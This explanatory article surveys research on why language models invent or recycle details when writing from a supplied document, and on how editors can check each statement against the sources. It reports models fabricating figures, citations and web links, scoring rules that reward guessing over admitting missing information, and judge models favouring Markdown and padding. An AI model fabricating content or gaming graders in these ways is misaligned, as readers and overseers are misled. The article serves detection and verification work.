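Most of these experiments are small, but Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models. Roig made the documents by filling fixed templates with facts from a database about a simulated world. Roig did not need people or another model to mark the answers, because the database showed what the documents contained and what they left out.

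Roig asked some questions about a fact in one document and others that required the model to combine several documents. To measure fabrication, Roig also asked about things that appeared in none of the documents and about optional details that a particular document omitted. The questions about omitted details closely resemble one about Birch's throughput. The fabrication rate is the share of the last two types of question that a model got wrong.

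Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures for selected models, with contexts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
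| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

At the shortest context length, the median model fabricated answers about a quarter of the time, and only seven of the 35 stayed below 10%. Most models got worse with more context, and GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to answering more than two thirds of these questions wrongly. None of the eleven models Roig tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, but those eleven included only one of the five that had been below 10% at 128,000 tokens.

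A model could be good at finding facts and still make them up. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered 90% to 91% of the single-document questions correctly, but their fabrication rates were 49.5% and 3.4%, respectively. An editor who tested them only on questions that the document answers would rate them about equally.

Roig's measure of fabrication is broader than the one used here, because it counts *any* specific answer about a missing detail. The documents came from shared templates, so a model asked for one entity's missing value could copy another entity's value from a neighbouring document. Roig would count that as fabrication, but it is the same kind of error as giving Birch Alder's 4 MB limit. The interference experiments, where almost all the wrong values were recycled, suggest this could be common. Longer contexts also held more documents, so fabrication may rise with length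 partly because there are more values to confuse. Checking whether each wrong answer appears elsewhere in the documents would separate copied values from invented ones.

Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, tested no proprietary models and notes that nobody has replicated the results with a different method. The tested models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest models.

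#### Does a lower temperature help?

Roig argues against setting the temperature to zero as a general rule, though people often do so to make a model stick to the facts. One reason is that a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, while a temperature of zero gave the lowest rate in the other 42.

This comparison favours higher temperatures less than it seems to, because it sets three of them (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) against zero. If temperature made no difference, each setting would be best about a quarter of the time, so zero would be best in about 22 of the 90 comparisons. It was best in almost twice that many, so the count gives no reason to think that raising the temperature reduces fabrication.

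Roig has better evidence of a different problem at temperature zero, which is that some models with long contexts repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of responses at 200,000 tokens, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1. Fabrication depended far more on the choice of model than on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely number after "Birch handles", but that number can still be wrong if the document doesn't contain the right one.

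### A source that never reached the model

Sometimes the document contains the answer but the model never receives it. A scanned PDF may have no readable text, a converter may drop the tables, or an application may cut off everything past a length limit. If the user supplies a link, the software may not open it, which is how the "Cash for Clunkers" conversation began.

The context may contain only a file name and a request, even though the user believes that the model has a source. That is often enough for the model to write an article, since "Birch message queue" suggests most of the usual headings. One of Usman's inputs was a support ticket showing that a call had taken place, but nobody had transcribed the call. Models asked to fill in a form about it quoted the customer, whose words they had never received.

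If the whole document is missing, the article should be generic throughout and match the source only by chance. If the document is cut off halfway, the article should follow the source at first and become less reliable where the text is missing. But errors near the end are weak evidence of a cut-off source, because Belem and colleagues found that later bullet points were generally less accurate than earlier ones even though the models had the complete documents. Checking the text that the application sent to the model is more reliable than guessing from the pattern of errors.

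### Parametric knowledge against the document

A model can also have the right passage in its context and still answer from its training. Suppose it has learned that queues like Birch usually keep messages for 168 hours. The Birch document gives 24, but the model might still write 168. That error would contradict the source, just as Alder's 72 hours would, but it would not come from any document in the context.

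*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026, not the Huang who studied context pollution) reviews 116 works on correcting such errors without retraining the model. It begins with an example passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model should not use that name to answer who holds the office today, but it should use it to answer who held the office *according to the document*. An article about the Birch document is like the second case, so the model should normally follow the document.

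Experiments have produced different results on how readily models favor what they have learned over a source. Huang describes experiments in which researchers replaced a name in a passage and found that the model's answer could depend on the entity as well as on the passage. Other researchers wrote a complete, coherent account that contradicted what the model had learned, and models followed it very readily when it was the only outside account. Huang concludes that a measured preference for memory or context depends partly on how the researchers wrote the conflict. A model might therefore override a bare "24 hours" in a table more easily than a paragraph explaining why Birch deletes messages after a day, though none of these experiments tested that.

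Labelling the sources has had small effects. One system, Astute RAG, uses labels to separate retrieved passages from text the model generated from memory. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

A more direct method is *context-aware decoding*, which runs the model with and without the passage and favours the words that the passage made more likely. Huang gives a general formula for methods of this type. In slightly simpler notation, each candidate word $w$ gets the score

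$$s(w) = a \log p_{\text{with}}(w) - b \log p_{\text{without}}(w),$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two terms. Take $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, and suppose that the model gives these probabilities for Birch's retention period:

| Candidate | With the document | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 168 hours | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.78 |

Ordinarily the model would favour 168. After the correction, 24 is more likely, at about 71%, because the document raised its probability eightfold. The method would have favoured a misprint in the document for the same reason.

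The method doesn't help with the missing throughput figure. If the document contains nothing about throughput and leaves the probability of "1.2 million" unchanged at $p$, the score is $1.5 \log p - 0.5 \log p = \log p$, which is the model's original log probability. Making a model rely more on its source corrects conflicts with the source, but it can't supply information the source lacks.

### Details joined or inferred wrongly

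Some statements look invented but come from a bad inference. A longer Birch document might say that a server can hold 40 partitions and, elsewhere, that one partition handled 30,000 messages a second in a test. A model could multiply the two and write that a server handles 1.2 million messages a second. That assumes 40 partitions run 40 times as fast as one, which is unlikely on a single machine. An editor who searched the document for "1.2 million" would find nothing and might call the figure a fabrication, even though the model derived it from the document.

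Belem and colleagues checked errors in news summaries by hand and found smaller distortions in 9% to 37% of them. A model might turn one person's opinion into a general claim, or mention only a bank when the document referred to banks and government agencies. Huang describes a summary that adds a plausible cause to an event. Every name in the sentence can be right even though the cause isn't in the document.

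Combining facts is harder for some models than finding them. In Roig's tests, Qwen3 14B answered 83% of single-document questions correctly but only 44% of those that required it to count, add up or compare facts across documents. Writing a comparison table for an article requires the same kind of work.

### Separate tests for separate failures

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of memory, reasoning and instruction following by writing different questions for each. They divided memory failures into wrong knowledge and missing knowledge, which gave four tests with 9,448 questions in all. The table shows error rates for three of the 24 models they tested.

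| Test | What the questions involve | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | common misconceptions, and people or things with the same name | 17.8% | 16.3% | 13.8% |
| Missing knowledge | recent news, fictional entities, private information and specialist subjects | 5.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Reasoning | problems that include the facts needed to solve them | 24.7% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
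| Instruction following | required formats, lengths and languages | 15.4% | 10.9% | 15.8% |

Separating the types of error shows that models have different weaknesses, which a single hallucination score would hide. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer reasoning errors than GPT-5.2 but more than twice as many errors on missing knowledge.

The four tests group questions by what each is meant to test, not by why a model got it wrong. A language model sorted the questions using each question and its reference answer, and human experts reviewed the results. A model can still fail a reasoning question because it misread the instructions or recalled a formula incorrectly. Some of the questions on missing knowledge come from public collections of science and medical questions, which may well have been in a model's training data. The error rates also include more than invention, because Wu and colleagues marked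 open-ended answers out of five and counted every lost mark as hallucination.

An invented throughput figure could fall under more than one of PRISM's four tests. The model has no knowledge of Birch's throughput, but it may also have been told to use only the document, and it may have inferred the number from something else. PRISM can help someone choose a model for a type of work, but it can't be used to determine why a model wrote a particular sentence in a finished article.

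### What training rewards

Training can also favour an answer over an admission of ignorance. Suppose that a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "the document doesn't say". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a one-in-a-thousand guess at Birch's throughput is worth more than admitting that the figure is missing. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

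$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer is penalized one point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. A model trained with the one-point penalty would learn to guess, including when it has a document that doesn't contain the answer.

This argument shows what a scoring rule would encourage, but not which rule produced a given model. Roig's results fit the idea that training matters, because size alone did not predict fabrication. Llama 3.1 405B fabricated at a lower rate than the 8B version, but the 70B version had a higher rate than either. Roig suggests that the better models were trained specifically not to fabricate. However, the study didn't compare training methods, and the model families also differ in their data and design.

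Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Its error rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its error rate rose from 12.0% to 29.6% on missing knowledge and from 35.3% to 61.9% on instruction following. Practice at producing solutions may have made the model less likely to answer "I don't know". But this was one small model trained on one narrow set of problems, so the training may simply have damaged its other abilities.

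They also found that refusing took about 6.3% more computation than answering in all four models they measured. This is weak evidence that models invent answers because it is easier. Such a constant difference would be expected if refusals simply involved slightly more text, and a model has no reason to save computation unless its training rewards it for doing so.

Rewarding only correct answers can also teach a model to neglect its source. In *ConvMem*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that read long documents in pieces and learn by trial and error which notes to keep. They report that these systems often gave correct-looking answers from earlier training instead of working from the text. A model gets the same reward whether it read the right answer or remembered it, so this training doesn't favor using the document unless the document and the model's memory disagree.

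## Why can a well-formatted overview be mostly invented or recycled?

A model can write a well-organised article about Birch with very little information about it. Most technical overviews have an introduction, headings for design and performance, a comparison table, a paragraph on limitations and a list of references. A model that has learned this pattern in training can reproduce it for almost any product, including one that doesn't exist.

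A comparison table looks complete only when every cell is filled. The Birch document describes one product, so if the article compares Birch with two others, the other columns must come from training or an earlier article, or be invented. A paragraph on limitations can look honest without containing anything specific to Birch. For example, "throughput depends on message size, hardware and network conditions" is true of every message queue. One way to test such a sentence is to replace Birch's name with Alder's. If it is just as plausible, the model could have written it without any information about Birch.

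### Refilling an old outline

A user who liked the Alder article may ask for one on Birch in the same format. Even if the user doesn't ask for the same format, the model may copy it if the Alder article is still in the context. The table shows what could happen if the model kept five of Alder's headings.

| Heading from the Alder article | What the Birch document gives | What the model might write |
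|---|---|---|
| Retention | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Replication | Raft | Raft |
| Maximum message size | nothing | Alder's 4 MB |
| Limitations | nothing | a sentence that is true of any queue |
| References | nothing | the title of a Birch manual that doesn't exist |

The headings suited Alder because the model had material for all five. For Birch it has material for only two, but it may still write something under the other three, as models did when Usman's forms had required fields.

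When the outline is longer, the source may cover less than half of its headings. Suppose the Alder article had ten headings and the Birch document covers three of them. If the new article has specific content under all ten, at least seven sections come from somewhere else. Most of the article would then be recycled, invented or drawn from training, even if the model reported everything in the source correctly. An editor who checked only the three topics in the document would find no mistakes.

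This is an inference from the example, not an experimental result. Apart from Usman's forms, the nearest evidence concerns references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models on questions from four academic fields. When the prompt didn't ask for references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, so all the fabricated citations came from prompts that did ask. This is partly true by definition, since a response without references can't contain an invented one, but it does mean that asking for references creates the opportunity to invent them. A "References" heading left over from the Alder article might have a similar effect, although the study tested explicit requests, not leftover headings.

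### Judges that prefer Markdown

People often use one language model, called a judge, to compare or grade the output of others. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether formatting affects the verdict. For 50 questions, a model wrote the same content twice, once in plain prose and once in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Five judges compared the two versions of each answer in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. Soumik defined style bias as

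$$b = P(\text{judge prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{judge prefers prose}),$$

so a judge that always chose Markdown would score +1 and an indifferent judge would score 0. The last column of the table comes from a smaller test that also included two people.

| Judge | Style bias, all questions | Style bias, coding and technical questions | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.85 | 97% |
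| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.85 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.90 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.15 | 53% |
| Two people | not tested | not tested | 57% |

Four of the five judges clearly favoured Markdown. Their preference was weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no bias, and much stronger for factual and technical questions. Each topic's score is based on only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but did not remove it.

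Some judges also favoured padding. Soumik had a model expand short answers to almost three times their length without adding new facts. Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the longer version, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. Some judges could therefore rate an article on Birch highly even if it repeats the same two facts under several headings.

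The two versions in the formatting test had the same content, so the test doesn't measure whether Markdown makes a judge more likely to accept a false statement. Soumik's results on another benchmark, LLMBar, are closer to that question. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. With a simple prompt, the judges chose correctly in only 66.5% to 83.5% of cases, though superficial appeal covers more than formatting. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

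### Human readers

Soumik had people compare 30 of the pairs, with the formatting rendered, to check whether Markdown made technical answers easier to read, which could justify the judges' preference for it. People chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, which suggests that most of the judges' preference is a bias that people don't share.

The comparison is very small, with only two people, one of whom was Soumik, who knew what the test was for. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 percentage points. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer every time.

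The percentages also understate one of the differences, because the judges sometimes declared ties and neither person did. Llama's 73% comes from 22 choices of Markdown and one of prose, with the rest ties or missing verdicts. Excluding those, it chose Markdown about 96% of the time.

Even a large version of this test would leave open whether good formatting makes an editor less careful. Soumik asked which answer people would rather read and use, but nobody had to find an invented figure. A better test would be to have people look for the same invented figure in a tidy table and in a plain paragraph.

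### References as a measurable case

References are easier to check in bulk than most of an article's contents, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. An audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, which appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026, checked 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier and filtered out likely false alarms. The software then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them.

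Of the 97.1 million references the software checked, 4,046, in 2,810 papers, were fabricated. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The rise fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit couldn't determine the cause. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues also considered deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no genuine identifier, so the audit may have missed many invented references, but Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many. They estimated that 91% of the 4,046 references it flagged were fabricated, so a few hundred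 may be real.

#### Rare in a literature, severe in a document

About one in 24,000 of all the references checked was fabricated, but Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* mentions one paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. A paper's reference list is therefore worth checking even though the overall rate of fabrication is low.

The 18 references also looked right. According to CIDRAP, each one fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic, listed real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. Readers could not use the correct formatting or familiar names to tell them from real references.

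Unlike this paper, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in a wider range of fields. It covered 111 million references from three collections of preprints and from PubMed Central, a collection of published papers. The researchers measured how many cited titles they could not find, and treated any increase over the level before ChatGPT as an estimate of hallucinated references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

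The two audits produced different estimates of how common fabricated references are. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated by August 2025. The *Lancet* audit, which used the same collection, found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of the other estimate. The figures measure different things, because the *Lancet* audit checked for individual fabrications among references with identifiers, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the rise in missing titles. Neither figure gives the probability that a particular reference in a particular article is fake.

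An article with one or two bad references can also pass a quick check. If two of its 40 references are invented and an editor looks up five at random, the chance of finding at least one invented reference is about 24%.

#### What slipped past reviewers

These audits also give indirect evidence about human readers. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation, which got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

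This shows that experienced readers miss invented references, but it isn't clear that the formatting persuaded them. Reviewers may simply not look references up. The *Lancet* paper cites an error rate of about a quarter for references in medical journals as a sign that checking them is not a standard part of peer review.

The text of a citation can give software some evidence of whether the work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier that looks only at this text. Given one fabricated citation and one real one at random, it would rank the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for citations from a model absent from its training. The strongest clue was a short author list, as fabricated citations had an average of 1.81 authors. This clue can help readers decide which references to look up first, but many real works also have one or two authors.

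### Invented web addresses

Some AI systems search the web before they answer and add links to their sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten such systems gave in response to 100 research questions. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

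The share of links with hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep-research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Gemini's reports averaged 113 links, so a typical report would contain about 15 hallucinated addresses. A reader could easily take so many links as evidence of thorough research.

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep-research systems hallucinated 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep-research links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that system. OpenAI's deep-research system hallucinated 3.5%, below the average for the simpler systems, even though it gave 41 links per report. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to their quality.

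This definition is also imperfect because an archive doesn't hold every page that ever existed, so some addresses counted as hallucinated may belong to real pages that have disappeared. Rao and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they left out pages that block automated visits, but gaps in the archive would make the estimates too high. They also tested systems that are no longer the newest.

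In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could use a link-checking tool to correct their own answers. The share of links that failed to load fell below 1% for all three (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). This is useful, but it improves an article's appearance more reliably than its contents, because the tool checks that a page exists without comparing it with the sentence that cites it. An article could therefore have working links and the same invented figures.

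### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It looked like a professional overview, with case studies from many countries and 45 numbered references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five of the references were accurate, 28 were garbled versions of sources that seem to exist (usually with the wrong title), and 12 were too vague or faulty to identify.

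GPTZero sells detection tools, and the article promotes the one it used. The company told Fortune (2026) that its reference checker is more than 99% accurate. In its own explanation, the company claims only that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed references, and says it produces more false alarms because it also flags any reference it can't verify online. In this case, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them.

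The problems extended from the references to the case studies. One described Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, as using AI agents to manage household energy. The closest source GPTZero could find was a press release about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up with an AI platform for commercial and industrial customers. The case study had apparently attributed Qurrent's product to Verbund and added details that aren't in the press release. Another case study cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

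GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI tool to find examples of agentic AI in each market. If so, the problem may have arisen much as it did with the refilled Alder outline, because the report had a place for an example from every country whether or not a good one existed.

GPTZero found this one report through an automated search for documents with hallucinated references. It shows how bad a polished document can be, but not how many consulting reports are like it.

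### An invented reference beside a true sentence

GPTZero also judged whether the likely source of each identifiable reference supported the text in the KPMG report. The following table combines GPTZero's two sets of labels and leaves out the 12 references it couldn't identify.

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the text | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
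| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Six of the 16 hallucinated references accompanied text that a real source fully supports, compared with only one of the five accurate references. A reference can therefore be wrong when the text beside it is right, and vice versa. With so few references, all labeled by one company, these results don't establish that bad references go with better text.

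This can easily happen when a person writes the sentence and a model supplies the reference. Topaz told CBS News that fake citations arise when an author states a fact and then asks an AI tool for a source. The author may have known the fact for years. A model can do something similar on its own, by taking a statement from the document in front of it and then filling the space for a reference with an invented title. (It can also attach a real document that it didn't use.)

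Suppose the Birch article says that Birch keeps messages for 24 hours and cites a "Birch Operations Guide" that doesn't exist. The model invented the guide but took the 24 hours from the supplied source. If the article also cited the same guide for the 4 MB limit, an editor would know that the citation was worthless, but not whether the limit came from the Alder article or from the model's weights.

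## How is each statement checked against both documents?

An editor who has both the Birch document and the Alder article can compare every statement in the new article with each of them. The comparison can't show which document caused a statement, but it does show whether the statement matches the source, the earlier article, both or neither. It takes four steps:

1. Split the article into statements that each name their subject and keep their conditions.
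2. For each statement, find the passages in each document that might bear on it.
3. Decide whether each document entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Record the result for each document separately.

The fourth step matters because many automatic methods pool the documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods count a claim as supported if *any* document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Its method labels each claim against each document separately, as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. The method was built to find claims on which sources disagree. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it correctly judged whether the documents conflicted for 93% of 2,293 claims.

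One of Liu and colleagues' rules would not suit the Birch article. They count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, because they want to reward answers that acknowledge several views. Under that rule, "Birch keeps messages for 24 hours and limits them to 4 MB" would pass even if the document supported only the 24 hours.

### Splitting the article into statements

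A checker that reads a whole sentence can return only one verdict, so the sentence about Birch has to become two statements. The Birch document supports one half and contains nothing about the other.

There is some evidence that checking smaller pieces finds more errors. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checking system that they sell, which puts questions about each part of a claim to several models. One of their test sets consists of news summaries several sentences long, most of them accurate. The system caught 33 of the 57 summaries that contained an error, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, eight depended on reading one sentence at a time to isolate a wrong detail. (AI agents sorted these errors, and nobody checked their work.)

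*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to select a checkable sentence, add any context it needs to stand alone, identify the relationships in it, and then split it into separate statements. Adding the context turns "It also limits them to 4 MB" into "Birch limits messages to 4 MB". If the previous paragraph mentioned two products, "it" could mean either, and the instructions let the model answer that it can't supply the context. This is better than guessing, because a wrong guess would give the statement the wrong subject before checking begins.

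Some sentences should produce no statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter may extract examples and hypothetical cases as if they were claims. For example, "Suppose a shop sends 500 orders a minute" isn't an assertion about Birch, and a checker that looked for it in the source would wrongly report it as unsupported.

*VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking method for long answers about veterinary medicine, examined how a model had split 120 segments of text into claims and found problems in 11 of them (9%). The split changed the meaning slightly in five cases, was incomplete in three, left unclear what a word such as "it" referred to in two, and produced an uninformative claim in one. Most of the problems were minor, and correcting them changed the scores very little.

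In technical writing, a slight change of meaning can make a false statement look true. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI-written software documentation, includes an example about Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters. An AI agent wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading releases. That default applies to new installations, but releases created with Helm 3 keep the old method after an upgrade unless the user switches them. If a splitter shortened the agent's sentence to "Helm 4 uses Server-Side Apply by default", a checker might accept it because the incorrect claim about upgrades would be gone.

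Errors of this type were common in the *DoGBench* audit. It found technical inaccuracies, such as a wrong scope, default or compatibility claim, in 36.6% of submissions, and fabricated content, such as an invented command, in only 6.1%. Many of the inaccuracies presented something that holds under narrow conditions as true in general.

The document can also contain a condition that the statement lacks. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label, "undercutter", for a passage that seems to support a claim until the reader considers missing conditions or other context. Suppose a footnote in the Birch document said that the 24 hours apply only to the paid version. The main text would still seem to support "Birch keeps messages for 24 hours", so a checker that read only that text would accept the statement.

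Keeping every detail in one statement causes the opposite problem. On a set of Wikipedia claims, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the component model alone. It sometimes rejected a claim because the source lacked a trivial detail. A reasonable rule is to keep a condition in the statement if removing it could make a false statement true or a true one false, and to check other details separately.

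### Finding the passages

A person can read a two-page specification in full for every statement, but a long manual requires a search. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines three search methods to find the source sentences for each sentence of a text. One ranks source sentences by the words they share with the sentence being traced and gives more weight to rare words. Another compares numerical representations of meaning, and the third looks for the longest sequence the two sentences share. Each method selects ten sentences, and *TROVE* keeps those that at least two methods selected.

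This search found about 77% of the sentences that people had identified as sources, and about a third of the sentences it returned were correct. The irrelevant sentences do little harm, since the next step can discard them. The missed sentences are a bigger problem, because an editor can't tell them from sentences that don't exist. If the Birch document contains "the broker deletes entries after one day", a search for "keeps messages for 24 hours" may not find it. Before recording that a document has nothing about a subject, an editor should search for synonyms and other units or, if possible, read the whole document.

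When the search finds the right passages, a checker seldom needs the rest of the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still caught 98% as many errors as a judge given all of it. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A mix-up between files can therefore affect the checker as well as the model that wrote the article, so a sudden rise in unsupported statements is a reason to confirm which document the checker received.

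Checking a statement about what a document *lacks* takes more than a few passages. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge without the passages found nothing wrong in three runs, but when given them, it found that they listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. If the Birch article claims that no throughput figures are available, a checker has to look through the whole Birch document.

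### Replacing the product's name

"Alder limits messages to 4 MB" does not entail "Birch limits messages to 4 MB". A strict checker would therefore find that neither document supports the statement about Birch, and a limit carried over from Alder would look the same as an invented one.

To find the match, the editor needs a second version of the check for the earlier article, with both product names replaced by the same placeholder. The statement about Birch and the sentence in the Alder article then both become "[PRODUCT] limits messages to 4 MB", so the article entails the statement. This version tests whether the earlier article makes the same claim about a different product, not whether the claim is true of Birch.

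The editor should keep product names in place when checking a statement against the supplied source. For example, the Birch document might mention that a competitor, Cedar, accepts messages of up to 8 MB. If the editor replaced every product name with the same placeholder, the document would seem to support an 8 MB limit for Birch. The Alder article may also mention several products, so the editor should note which product's details matched.

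The placeholders a statement needs depend on what it mentions. "Birch keeps messages for less time than Alder" needs a different placeholder for each product, or it would compare a product with itself. A statement about "Birch 3.2" won't match one about "Alder 7.1" unless the version numbers also have placeholders, even if the rest was copied. "Raft elects its leader by majority vote" doesn't mention a product, so it needs no placeholder.

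Here are the results for the five statements in the Birch article:

| Statement | Birch document, name kept | Alder article, name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Birch keeps messages for 24 hours | supports it | different value (72 hours) |
| Birch limits messages to 4 MB | nothing | matches |
| Birch uses Raft | supports it | matches |
| Birch handles 1.2 million messages a second | nothing | nothing |
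| Raft elects its leader by majority vote | nothing | nothing |

Checking both documents distinguishes the 4 MB limit from the invented throughput figure. The last two rows are still identical, although one statement is fabricated and the other is correct and comes from training. If the article had given Birch's retention as 72 hours, that figure would have contradicted the Birch document and matched the Alder article.

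### A table for 40 statements

Suppose a longer article on Birch contains 40 statements, and a careful editor has compared each one with both documents. In this count, a document "does not support" a statement that it either contradicts or omits, though the editor's notes should distinguish the two cases.

| | Earlier article matches | Earlier article does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports | 6 | 10 | 16 |
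| Source does not support | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The Birch document supports 16 of the 40 statements. Of the other 24, half match the earlier article, so the model invented at most 12. An editor who had only the Birch document might conclude that the model had invented all 24, or 60% of the article.

The 12 statements that match only the earlier article may not all come from it. Two queues may share a common default, and the model may know that default from training. A match is stronger evidence when the shared wording or detail is more distinctive, but showing that the Alder article caused a statement requires a test with that article removed. The six statements that match both documents are safe to publish if the source is correct, whichever document the model used.

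### Entailment models and prompted models

Checking 40 statements against two documents takes 80 decisions, so a publisher with many articles will probably want software to make them. One option is an *entailment model*, usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts. It receives a passage and a statement and gives the probabilities that the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. These are the three results that the third step requires.

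The other common option is to give a general-purpose language model the document, the statement and written instructions. It can handle longer documents and explain its verdict. Hobbs and Hinson also describe a newer type, the *decision model*, which gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard for checking claims against documents.

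A small entailment model can do as well as a prompted model on some texts and much worse on others. Kumar and colleagues used one to link each claim to its evidence. In answers based on retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a prompted model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their sources, it scored 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. It might therefore work for a Birch article that repeats the specification's terms, but not for one that explains the product in new words.

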